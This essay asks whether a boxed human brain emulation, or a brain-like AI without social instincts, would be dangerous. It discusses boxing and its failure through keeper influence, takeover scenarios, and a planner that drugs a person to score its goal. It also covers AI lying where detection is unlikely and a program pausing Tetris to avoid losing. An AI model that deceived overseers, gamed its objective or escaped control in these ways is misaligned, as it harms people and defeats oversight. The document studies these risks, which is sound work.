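# Would an emulated human confined in a box be dangerous, and would its indifference to human welfare be malevolent?

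## What is the argument that a boxed human mind would be dangerous?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. An emulation would be a program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. No human emulation exists. Neuroscientists have only partial emulations, which reproduce some of a brain's workings. People who write about the risks of advanced AI have argued over emulations since at least 2008. One worry is that a single emulated mind, even on a computer cut off from the outside, could threaten humanity if it did not care what happened to people.

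Making an emulation would take a scan of a brain, an understanding of how its cells compute, and a computer big enough to run the result. Max Schons describes the steps in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). To map the wiring, researchers slice preserved brain tissue very thinly, image each slice under a microscope and trace every cell from one image to the next. To model how the cells behave, they record when neurons fire in living brains, then adjust each model neuron's formula until it fires as the real one did. The finished program repeatedly calculates each model neuron's output from the signals reaching it and sends that output along the wiring. It also needs the brain's update rules, which describe how cells and their connections change with experience, because without them the copy could not form new memories. Schons also includes hormones and some cells other than neurons. He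 expects the first human emulations to be generic, with data from many brains, so a copy of a particular person would come later.

A box is an isolated computer whose only contact with the outside world is a narrow channel, such as a text terminal. Its keepers are the people who run the computer, monitor the channel and decide what passes through it. Schons thinks a human-scale emulation would probably need all the computing power of a large datacentre, so the box might be a whole building disconnected from outside networks.

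### A copied person, a brain-like AI and an imitator

The term "human-like mind" can refer to machines that have very little in common. An emulation gets its character from the person it copies. If the copying went well, it would have that person's memories, loyalties and conscience, as well as any faults, such as a bad temper.

Unlike an emulated human, a brain-like AI would use learning and planning methods like the brain's without being a copy of any person. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such systems, says that he does not mean whole brain emulation and that a brain-like AI need not have human drives. Its wants would come from a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens as good or bad. According to Byrnes, older parts of the human brain do this scoring by making food pleasant to the hungry and injury painful.

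An imitation-trained model, such as a language model, gets its abilities largely from learning to predict what humans write or do. Byrnes stresses how strange this is. When the next letter in a training text is an "a", training directly makes the model more likely to produce an "a" at that point. The link is less direct in people, because hearing a sentence sharpens a listener's expectations about sound, while speaking one requires commands to the mouth and larynx. Schons, who comes from neuroscience, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles.

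How well "imitation-trained" describes the newest language models is open to dispute, because developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that imitation still explained about 99% of skilled output. In his illustration, which he calls somewhat made up, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof rises from one in 10⁵⁰ before training to one in a thousand after imitation, and then to 30% after the later stages. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, which is closer to 95% but still most of the improvement. A commenter on Byrnes's later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) objects that the share of reinforcement learning keeps growing and that the older evidence may not stay relevant for long.

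Suppose the keeper on night duty types that he has chest pains, then stops typing. The only useful thing the program in the box can do is sound an alarm in the corridor. An emulation of a kind nurse would presumably sound it for the same reasons the nurse would, and anyone who doubts this needs to explain how the copy came to differ from the nurse. A brain-like AI might understand heart attacks as well as the nurse does, but it would have no reason to act unless its designers had found a way to make it care about a stranger's survival, or it expected to need this keeper tomorrow. A model trained to imitate people would probably sound the alarm because people in its training data do so, but it might not in circumstances unlike anything in that data. A good reason to distrust one of these machines may therefore not apply to the others.

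### The argument in five premises

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its scattered parts, it runs like this:

1. People can run a human mind, or a mind much like one, on an isolated computer.
2. Such a mind may be indifferent to human welfare: it may give the good or harm of other people no weight.
3. An indifferent mind will harm people when that serves its ends.
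4. Such a mind could gain abilities that no human prisoner has, for instance by thinking thousands of times faster than a person or by running as many copies at once.
5. The box does not remove the danger, because keepers who get anything useful out of the mind also let it influence them.

It follows that running such a mind might endanger people well beyond the room it sits in.

The word "might" matters because every premise after the first is uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. Someone who gives each of the remaining four premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a one in sixteen chance of catastrophe. That makes the catastrophe unlikely, but it is still an enormous risk when everyone's lives are at stake, so a person can think the argument is probably wrong and still want somebody to work on the problem.

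The premises also need to be true of the same machine. A callous man in an ordinary cell is a problem for his guards but hardly one for humanity, and a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than its keepers may be no problem if it wishes them well. Much loose talk about boxed minds combines examples of callousness from one kind of mind with examples of speed from another, which doesn't show that any single mind would be dangerous.

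People who accept all five premises could still disagree about whether to call the result malevolent. In the narrow sense, malevolence means wanting others to be harmed for its own sake. An indifferent mind doesn't want that, and if it leaves the keeper on the floor, it does so because he does not figure in its plans. Whether the word should also cover callous disregard is partly a question about language and partly one about blame. The risk may also not be peculiar to emulation. Every premise still makes sense if "capable AI" replaces "human mind" in the list above, so it may matter little to the argument that the mind is human. But it may also change the odds a great deal, since a copied human starts out with human feelings.

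### Where the pieces come from

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated "foom" on the blog Overcoming Bias. Foom is the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that one small project would outpace the rest of the world. Their posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), discuss emulations at length. Hanson used emulations as his test case because he understood that kind of machine intelligence best. He pictured dozens of groups entering the race once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, with the leader hardly more than a year ahead, followed by an economic boom that would be very fast but otherwise familiar. He thought self-interest would discourage the winners from wanton destruction, as it always had.

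Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, thought this far too complacent. In one of his scenarios, a government scans a few clever and loyal people and copies them by the million. It tests some copies to destruction to check their loyalty and resets the rest to saved states so that their values cannot drift. Shulman also pointed out that self-interest protects the weak only while the strong can profit by trading with them or taxing them, and that this protection would end once human labour earned less than it cost to keep a human alive. Hanson told him that he sounded like Dr. Strangelove, and asked why copies should be expected to stay united when twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

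Shulman's scenario supports the premise about abilities, since it relies mostly on copying and speed. It gives much less support to the premise about indifference. His emulations are dangerous to everybody else because they care a great deal about their government or their cause. So proof that a copy keeps its human attachments would not settle whether it is safe, since that also depends on what it is attached to.

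Yudkowsky put emulations in the "modified-human family", separate from AI proper, and expected human problems from them, such as resentment of exploitation and "smart people that seemed nice at first all slowly going insane". He also found it hard to believe that a large population of faster, smarter copies would let ordinary humans trade them as property for more than a week.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 to debate before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky described a small team that takes a few new insights down to the basement and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he loved and had stolen from someone else, whom he did not name.

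In that story, "brain" and "box" meant something different from what they mean in the argument about a boxed human. When an audience member asked about a team that builds an artificial human brain, Yudkowsky answered that he had nothing like that in mind. He thought the human brain was a terrible design and that copying it would miss the point of building a better intelligence. The box was only the computer, and it stood for how small the project was. Nobody in the story is trying to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky joked that the basement would have no windows, but he was talking about the team's secrecy.

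Hanson's main objection in 2011 to Yudkowsky's basement AI was that minds are powerful because of how much they contain. He compared the AI to a new city in the desert with a superb street plan and no residents. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he said that a machine which had to rediscover the world would stay far behind unless it could inherit what people already know. This is a decent objection to the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, but a poor one to an emulation, because a copied adult starts with everything the original had learned. A boxed human is therefore more worrying than that AI in this respect.

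An audience member also objected that, however fast a mind thinks, it has to deal with exchanges and factories that run at their own pace. Yudkowsky replied that it could build its own infrastructure. An AI that understood how proteins fold, he said, could email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and have the protein back in three days. At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes 31 seconds. He said that all the time since Socrates would take about eight hours, but the same arithmetic gives nearer 21. His answer assumes that the AI can send email. A boxed mind could do so only if a keeper gave it access, and most of the dispute about boxed minds is over whether a keeper would.

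The debate's motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry did of theirs. The audience favored it by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterward. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson plays down this result, arguing that contrarians usually win such debates. He had told the audience that the basement scenario had a small chance of coming true and that somebody ought to be working on it. According to Kaj Sotala's summary, in the same book as the posts, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, while Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

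Byrnes revived the phrase in June 2025 as the subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1*. He keeps the small team, the modest computer and the unprepared world, but drops the requirement that the AI rewrite itself. He also brings back the brain, as proof that some fairly simple learning method can produce minds able to invent science from nothing. Once researchers find that method, he guesses, training a human-level AI will take something like one gaming graphics card, and getting from the earliest impressive version to superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of work. A commenter replies that weaker and more expensive versions would come first, on big clusters and probably in combination with language models, and would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter seems more likely to be right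 about timing, if only because Byrnes supports his figures mostly with his own reading of neuroscience. Byrnes also bets that language models will never reach superintelligence themselves. One objection is that somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if it existed. Byrnes answers that many mathematical proofs were hard to find, even though they seem elegant afterwards.

He fears brain-like AI because he thinks it would by default lack the social instincts that make most people care about one another. He also describes a sealed box in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he imagines shutting millions of language models away for the equivalent of thousands of years to see whether they develop new sciences. The seal in that thought experiment is meant to keep out outside help, not to contain the models.

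The fullest defence of the premise about indifference therefore concerns a machine that Byrnes carefully distinguishes from a copied person. In the 2008 and 2011 exchanges, the reasons given for thinking a copied person would be dangerous are speed, numbers and divided loyalties. The exchanges contain little to explain why someone who cared about others would stop caring once copied, beyond Yudkowsky's aside about nice people slowly going insane.

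## Would a copy of a human stop caring about people?

One argument that a copy would still care about people starts with a kind nurse who sounds the alarm for a man with chest pains. Whatever makes her do this is somewhere in her brain, in the wiring, the chemistry and the rules by which both change. A faithful copy has all of these, so it should have her conscience too. Unlike designers of other kinds of AI, the people who make the copy don't need to know how a conscience works, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language he can't read.

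Even people who dislike the idea of emulation tend to accept that a copy would still care about people. One opponent of the research argued in 2026 that it would probably do harm, because half-finished emulations would help others build dangerous AI. But the writer called a finished emulation "aligned or mostly-aligned", meaning that its goals would largely match human ones. The writer also warned that it would be very powerful, since it could think fast and alter its own mind, and that it would be cut off from the rest of humanity, but thought the risk was probably worth taking given the danger from other kinds of AI.

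The researcher davidad has a plan to emulate people before 2040 so that AI safety researchers can work much faster. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue about the plan, the organiser suggests that a copied human might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. Lisa Thiergart, another participant, adds that this argument weakens as the copy becomes less faithful. A sceptical 2026 memo on emulation, however, argues that researchers can see into a language model far more easily than into a brain, and questions whether even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike ordinary life.

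An emulation might not care about people for several reasons. It may never have cared, either because the person scanned did not or because the copying lost whatever made that person care. It may have cared at first and then stopped. Or it may care a great deal, but only about other emulations. These possibilities call for different precautions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

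### Some people never cared much

The simplest way to get an uncaring emulation is to scan an uncaring person. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and antisocial behaviour, and estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the measure. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. Most of those studies used questionnaires. The standard clinical instrument is a 20-item checklist that a rater scores from an interview and the person's records, and a score of 30 out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Studies that used the checklist or a version of it gave a pooled estimate of only 1.2%.

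The rate may be lower still. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 people's answers to a personality questionnaire. About 0.55% met the clinical threshold and about 1.65% met a looser one. Someone who scanned a random stranger would therefore have about a one in 180 chance of copying a psychopath by the clinical threshold, or one in 60 by the looser one.

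The choice wouldn't be random, though, and the likely ways of choosing could make the odds worse. Scanning will probably destroy the brain, so living volunteers will be unusually willing to take risks. An ambitious company might want to copy its most successful executive. Sanz-García and colleagues' meta-analysis put the rate of psychopathy at 12.9% in samples from organisations, which included managers and advertising staff, against 1.9% in community samples. The higher figure is uncertain because it comes from only three studies with 668 people between them, but it is consistent with an online survey of 5,400 people cited in the meta-analysis. In that survey, company heads had some of the highest levels of psychopathic traits and nurses some of the lowest.

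This kind of callousness does damage among ordinary humans. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) cites British research in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share of the population. Some of that violence presumably comes from poor self-control, which is also part of the diagnosis, so the figure does not isolate the effect of callousness.

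Nor is psychopathy the same as indifference in the strict sense of giving others no weight at all. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, came close to measuring the weight directly. They compared 288 people with very high scores on a psychopathy questionnaire, most of them recruited through a charity's website, with 427 others. Each participant imagined a list of 100 people, from the closest person in their life at number 1 to a stranger at number 100, and named real people for seven of the places. They then chose, again and again, between keeping a sum such as $155 and splitting $150 equally with one of those people. The point at which someone switches from keeping to sharing shows how much they would give up for that person. The amounts fall along a curve:

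v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a participant would give up for the person at place N, V₀ is a fixed starting value, and k is how steeply concern falls with distance. With invented numbers, someone with V₀ of $80 and k of 0.05 would give up $40 for the person at place 20, while someone with the same V₀ and k of 0.5 would give up about $7. Nero and colleagues found that concern fell more steeply as psychopathy increased, and that this partly accounted for the high scorers' worse behaviour. They measured reduced concern for others, which is some way short of having no concern at all.

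The same curve helps distinguish the different failures. The emulation of a psychopath starts with a high k. An emulation that stops caring starts with an ordinary k, which then rises. One that comes to care only about its own kind may keep the same k while biological humans move down its list. If the keeper drops from place 20 to place 100, the generous person in the example, with the same k, gives up $13 for him instead of $40.

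Copying someone who never cared about people is the best documented of these routes, since such people exist and psychologists can often identify them. It is also the easiest to avoid, because the makers can choose someone who has behaved decently for decades. That safeguard weakens if Schons is right that the first human emulations will be generic, because they would have no single original whose record anyone could check.

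### Errors in the copy

Even if the makers choose well, they still have to get the copy right. The hardest part is the update rules, which govern how neurons and their connections change over time. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and its connections strengthen or weaken for a second or so after heavy use. Lasting changes in connection strength take minutes to hours, and connections grow or disappear over days to weeks. The slower processes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood.

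An emulation that left out the slow processes altogether could not change permanently, so its affections could hardly drift. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser says Davidad has compared such a copy to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. The copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would be of little use, and its makers would be under pressure to add the missing rules before they fully understood them.

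Wrong rules are more worrying than missing ones. The 2026 memo compares them to a daily drug that the copy cannot stop taking. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and tranquillisers such as Valium make it harder to form memories. A difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still talk and reason. The fast machinery therefore seems to tolerate a lot of damage, while small chemical changes can alter mood, learning and personality. A copy with slightly wrong update rules would probably talk sensibly and remember its childhood, but gradually become someone else.

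This could wear away concern for others. Suppose the connections behind the nurse's pleasure at a patient's recovery weaken slightly too easily in the copy. On the first day the copy answers every question as she would, so an interview then would not reveal the fault. But each new experience leaves those connections a little weaker than it would have left hers, and the next experience acts on a brain that is already slightly different from hers. After a month of good news about patients, the copy may feel nothing when it hears more.

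Finding such faults in advance is difficult because the microscopes that show connections in full detail destroy the tissue. Researchers can watch a single connection in a living mouse's brain grow or shrink over days, but they cannot read its full molecular state more than once. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and destroying them at different moments to read their state. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. For these reasons, the memo's writer thinks it quite possible that uploading someone would produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

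That is a good reason not to rely on an early emulation, but a weaker reason to expect it to be indifferent to people. The drug evidence comes from real people, but it concerns mood, memory and style of thinking, and drunk people are as likely to be sentimental as cold. There is no particular reason to expect an error in the update rules to damage compassion but leave the ability to plan intact, and a copy too muddled to plan would mainly endanger itself. But compassion can fail before much else does. People with one form of frontotemporal dementia often lose sympathy for others early in the illness, while their memory is still fairly good. So copying errors could produce a dangerous emulation that lacks compassion but can still plan, though nobody can say how often they would.

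Shores (2011) argues more broadly in *Misbehaving Machines* that even a replica of a specific person's mind would develop differently from its original over time. One of his reasons is that brains may depend on continuous signals and random noise, which a digital program might not reproduce. He may well be right, but people also diverge from their younger selves, mostly without losing their consciences, so divergence alone doesn't show that a copy would become indifferent to people.

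Machine learning might supply one. Researchers with gaps in their data could let a learning program adjust the unknown parts of the emulation until the whole thing worked. Some models of fruit-fly brain circuits already get missing values this way. The opponent of emulation research argues that many different mechanisms can do the same job, and that it is much easier to find one that works than to find the one humans use. Researchers would have plenty of training signals for usefulness but few for being human or being good. The opponent imagines a patched-together copy that is just like a person over 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because the parts that do its learning were never human. The difference might become obvious within minutes or only after months, depending on how quickly the strange learning built up.

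This kind of patching is more likely than random error to produce a capable but uncaring mind. Random errors would tend to damage both the nurse's planning and her kindness. Training for performance repairs her planning but not her kindness, unless somebody finds a way to test for kindness.

The participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discuss an extreme version, in which a large model learns to predict brain activity the way language models learn to predict text. Thiergart worries that it might produce the right outputs through different inner workings and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant calls such systems "humanish" and is more hopeful about a true emulation, which has to follow the brain's structure. The simplest way to fake a great many human traits may be to have them. A sensible test would be to check whether the emulation's responses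 have the same causes as a living brain's, though this would be slow if the drift takes months. Nobody has lived with machine-learned replacements for the brain's own way of learning, so there are no human cases to consult. The mechanism is familiar from other AI systems, but its effect on an emulation is conjecture.

### Isolation

A perfect copy of a kind person might still change because of how it has to live. Solitary confinement, in which prisons isolate people for 22 to 24 hours a day, is the closest human experience to life in a box that researchers have studied at scale. *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system* reports that about 48,000 people were in solitary confinement in 2021 and that a tenth of them had been there for three years.

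Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies of 382,440 prisoners, roughly 23% of whom had spent time in solitary. Every study compared them with prisoners who had not, to separate the effects of solitary from those of prison itself. Five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners, had symptom scores that the researchers could combine. Isolated prisoners scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on psychological symptoms overall and 0.38 higher on hostility, which covered animosity, destruction of property and aggression. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner was more hostile than about 65% of the others. That is a noticeable difference, but far from a change of character in everyone who is isolated.

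It is uncertain how much of the hostility isolation caused. Most of the studies looked at prisoners at one point in time or worked backwards from records, and many did not report how long the isolation had lasted. Prisons also do not choose whom to isolate at random. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of being sent to solitary as a punishment were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder, and 1.66 times as high for those with a personality disorder. Some prisoners may therefore have been hostile before they were isolated. In one Canadian study that followed prisoners for up to two months, those in solitary improved overall, and their aggression did not differ from that of the others. In a Danish study, however, isolated prisoners stayed depressed and anxious while the others got better.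 The evidence that isolation harms people is still fairly convincing, especially for self-harm, which Giguère and colleagues report was far more common among New York jail inmates in punitive isolation.

None of this shows that isolated people stop caring. The symptom scales measured hostility, and nobody asked the prisoners what they would give up for a sister or a stranger. A prisoner who hates the guards still cares what happens to them, though he wants them to fare badly. Luigi and colleagues connect the hostility to feelings of unjust treatment, frustration and rage, which would make little sense in someone to whom other people no longer mattered.

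Research on loneliness is more relevant, though the isolation it covers is much milder. Yin and Lee (2023), in *Exposure to loneliness cues reduces prosocial behavior*, had 131 people play a game in which they could act for the group or for themselves, and those reminded of loneliness chose the group less often. Huang, Liu and Liu (2016), in *Does Loneliness Necessarily Lead to a Decrease in Prosocial Behavior?*, surveyed 305 Chinese adults and found that lonelier people were less inclined to every kind of helping except helping in public. In their experiment with another 177 adults, lonely women were more willing to help when others could see them. Loneliness apparently weakens the urge to help but strengthens the wish for company, and the second effect sometimes outweighs the first. An emulation might be particularly eager to please its keeper if it never spoke to anyone else.

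Isolation seems to affect people differently when it isn't a punishment. In *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) followed 27 people who spent about ten months at a remote research station. The crews filled in questionnaires on coping and mood nine times, and several measures were lowest in midwinter, a pattern the researchers compared to hibernation. The crews had volunteered, had one another for company and knew when they would leave, but a boxed emulation might have none of these advantages.

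The prison findings apply only loosely to a boxed emulation, whose conditions could be better or worse than a prisoner's. Prisoners in solitary usually have some human contact and always have a body. *Reforming solitary confinement* describes their conditions as typically short of complete isolation or sensory deprivation. An emulation with no simulated body or surroundings would be worse off than any of them. Running faster than a human brain could isolate it further. At 100 times human speed, it would experience the minute a keeper takes to type a reply as an hour and 40 minutes.

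But keepers can help an emulation in ways that no prison can help an inmate. They can pause it between messages, so that it never experiences the wait, or restore it to a state saved before it became distressed. They can also give it company, since hardware that runs one emulation at ten times human speed should be able to run ten at human speed. Much of the harm of solitary confinement also comes from things other than isolation. Luigi and colleagues cite evidence that the attitude of the staff may trouble prisoners as much as being alone, and they describe poor treatment for mental illness and sometimes outright abuse. There is decent human evidence that an isolated emulation would become distressed, and perhaps hostile, but the idea that it would become indifferent is a guess.

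### Editing, selection and power

An emulation's makers would be tempted to improve it. Since nobody understands brains well enough to redesign one, they might use trial and error. They would copy the emulation many times, make a small random change to each copy, test the copies on hard problems, keep the best and repeat the process. Writers on AI risk have worried about this for years because the tests would measure only ability. A change that dulled the emulation's sympathy would be kept if it also sharpened its reasoning, or if it happened to be in the same copy as another change that was useful.

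Even rare accidents add up over many rounds. If, for illustration, each round carried a 2% risk of damaging compassion in a way the tests miss, the chance that compassion would still be intact after 50 rounds would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The choice of subject is also a problem. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so the method would create a great many psychologically broken copies. Anybody horrified by that would refuse to go through with it, leaving only people who could tolerate it. A possible counterweight is that people keen on uploading today are often also worried about AI safety.

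It would help if the makers left long gaps between rounds of improvement, because the improved copies could use the time to work out how to improve themselves without further damage. The makers could also stop after a modest gain, or keep values fixed by resetting copies to saved states, as in Shulman's scenario. All this is conjecture about emulations, and the human evidence is indirect. If a common antidepressant or one altered enzyme can change how someone feels or thinks, a change large enough to make them much cleverer can't be relied on to leave everything else unchanged.

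Power might also make a copy stop caring about people. The 2026 opponent of emulation research worries that power could corrupt a copy that made itself vastly more intelligent, but thinks safeguards could probably prevent this. Many rulers became crueller in office, but it is hard to tell whether power changed them or let them do what they had always been willing to do. The high rate of psychopathy that Sanz-García and colleagues found in organisations is ambiguous in the same way, since callous people may be better at getting jobs there. Choosing carefully whom to copy would deal with much of the problem if power mostly reveals character, but no choice would be safe enough if power changes it.

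A boxed emulation would begin with almost no power, so resentment may be the more immediate concern. It would be a person who remembers freedom and whose keepers could pause, copy or delete it. Yudkowsky expected emulations to resent exploitation, and evidence from humans makes this plausible. *The Missing Measure of Loneliness* describes a 2017 experiment in which people who had been excluded retaliated with antisocial behaviour or aggression, and captivity is much worse than a brief snub in a laboratory. Resentment also differs from indifference, since a resentful emulation still cares what happens to its keepers and may want them to come to harm.

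### Caring only about its own kind

An emulation could keep its original's conscience intact and still become dangerous to biological humans if it came to feel that they were not its people. Humans have often limited their concern in this way, as did the many slave owners who loved their own children. Nearly everyone does so to a lesser degree. The curve that Nero and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices shows that people give up much more for someone close than for a stranger. Hardship can narrow people's concern further. According to *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction*, a study of loneliness and empathy, some research has found that lonely people become more helpful when the person in need is alienated in the same way.

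Emulations might come to see biological humans as outsiders, though this is conjecture. Their situation would encourage it, because they would live at the same speed as each other and fear the same keepers, while a conversation with a biological human might feel weeks long. But a newly copied person's parents, children and friends would all be biological, and the copy wouldn't stop loving them because they talked slowly. Hanson's doubt that copies would stay united also applies here, since emulations may never see themselves as one group.

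Emulations could harm people severely even without hating them. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about Hanson's book on an economy of emulations, warns that emulations could find a way to take all the income of biological humans, who would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. That choice would depend largely on whether the emulations saw biological humans as part of their own group.

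That scenario requires a large population of emulations, and a single one in a box has no group of its own to prefer. But its keepers could accidentally create such a group if they ran other emulations to keep it company. Regular contact with its old friends and family would also relieve some of its loneliness and give it continuing reasons to care about people outside, but each conversation would be another channel out of the box.

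## What if the mind works like a brain but lacks social instincts?

A faithful copy of a kind person comes with whatever made that person kind, but the makers of a brain-like AI would borrow only the brain's way of learning and have to supply its motives themselves. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that a powerful AI of this sort would by default be a ruthless sociopath that would lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He admits that this is a very strange and specific thing to expect of a machine, but he expects it because of what he thinks being good at anything difficult requires.

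### Two explanations of competence

Suppose an AI founds a company, staffs it and runs it well for years. An AI choosing actions at random would essentially never manage this, so something must explain why it keeps finding the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may have learned by imitation, predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Or it may want certain things to happen and search for actions that make them happen, which he calls consequentialism.

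An imitator picks up human scruples along with human skills, because most of the people it imitates have some. Search has no such source of scruples. A planning program considers possible actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the best score. If its goal is G, it picks the action a with the highest value of

P(G | a)

which is the probability of reaching the goal given that action. Let G be "the human is happy", and suppose, with invented numbers, that helping with her work would succeed 60% of the time, a holiday 75% and a euphoric drug in her tea 99%. The program drugs her. It may know perfectly well that she would object, but her objection isn't part of the score. Byrnes calls algorithms of this kind "ruthless-ifiers", because they turn a harmless-sounding aim into a ruthless one.

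A rule against lying goes wrong in a similar way. Trainers can punish only the lies they notice, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. If a lie earns 10 points and getting caught loses 100, the AI gains on average by lying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. An AI that became a better liar would then lie more often under the same rules.

Programmers have seen search behave like this for years, at least in games. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a program that paused Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. Cases like this are good evidence that search exploits any gap between the score and what the programmers meant, but weaker evidence about how a program would treat people, since nobody's welfare was at stake in Tetris. Byrnes is happy for ruthless planners to play chess and design chips, but he worries about the same kind of search in a machine that understands people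 and can act on them.

### The part that learns and the part that wants

Humans also plan and search, yet most don't drug their friends. Byrnes explains this by a division of labour in the brain. Learning happens mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, while wants come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Foom & Doom 1* treats the cortex as more or less one learning method, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random connections. With this same design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. A commenter who has modelled some of the brain's deeper structures suspects that they contribute more to intelligence than Byrnes allows, which would make the division less clean.

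Byrnes imagines a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream to show what the learning part can and can't do alone. Someone watching him learns that the queue leads to ice cream within a few minutes and that nobody minds, but this gives them no reason to join unless they already like ice cream. Most people would also feel something about Ahmed himself, and might pity him if he looked sad, or sneer at him. A person with no social drives would do neither, however well they understood him. Byrnes points out that understanding what others want doesn't produce concern for them, since hunters think about what an animal wants just before they kill it.

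An AI with only the learning part could therefore come to know people extremely well, including what hurts them, and have no reason to spare them. But Byrnes thinks no brain-like AI could do much without reinforcement learning, which he sees even in a mathematician who becomes less likely to try a method of proof after it fails on a similar problem. So the makers have to reward the AI for something. If they reward it for profit or for solving puzzles, it will have strong wants that don't include anyone's welfare. Byrnes pictures an empty slot in the source code labelled "reward function", and says nobody knows what to put there to stop the AI from trying to kill everyone.

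Psychopathy is some evidence that a brain can be competent without much compassion. *Foom & Doom 2* cites a popular book in which therapy sessions about empathy mainly taught a psychopath to fake it better. That is only an anecdote, and even people with strong psychopathic traits generally retain some concern for others. A brain-like AI without social drives would be a more extreme case than any human psychologists have studied.

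### What the instincts contribute

Byrnes has spent years trying to work out which social drives evolution gave humans. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he names two that he thinks matter most for making people decent. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way for what a friend thinks of us, so it feels good when friends like and admire us. Both drives reverse for enemies, which makes their suffering enjoyable and picking a fight with them attractive. Byrnes would leave the hostile versions out of an AI.

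Sympathy would not be enough without a drive to seek approval. An AI whose only reward came from believing that people felt good might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. It would care how people felt and still be as ruthless as the program that drugged the tea. Approval Reward works against this because people imagine how those they admire would see them, and so come to take pride in being honest or respecting other people's wishes. This pride can last when nobody is watching. Some people want to be worthy of Jesus or even of a cartoon character, whose approval they can't get by brainwashing. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes closely links the belief that AI will be hard to make safe with the expectation that it will lack Approval Reward.

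The instincts also have to respond to the right beings. Byrnes thinks that human brains have inborn detectors for things like faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that experience then widens or narrows the range of beings a person cares about. An AI with slightly wrong detectors might care about people as little as people care about bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that humans needed.

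All this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls his main account of the circuits a sketch. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but he can't yet write that code.

Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that the instincts do as much as he thinks. One commenter points to the amount of routine cruelty in history and attributes most of people's decency to good incentives. Byrnes replies with the case of Alice, an old woman alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, whose choice nobody will ever discover. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her, and he predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort her. The commenter agrees that such care is real but says that it is weak compared with other motives and that many people would not do as much for a parent. The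 example does show that decency does not come only from incentives. But a dying daughter is among the easiest people to care about, so the example is weak evidence of how an AI with the same instincts would treat billions of strangers.

### Thousands of years in a sealed box

Byrnes thinks an AI can't rely on imitating people for both its skills and its scruples once it has to go far beyond what people already know. If it could, nobody would need to solve the reward problem. He uses his sealed box to test this, asking whether language models left alone in a simulated world would ever build new sciences. Humans have done something like this since 30,000 BC, without training data from an outside intelligence.

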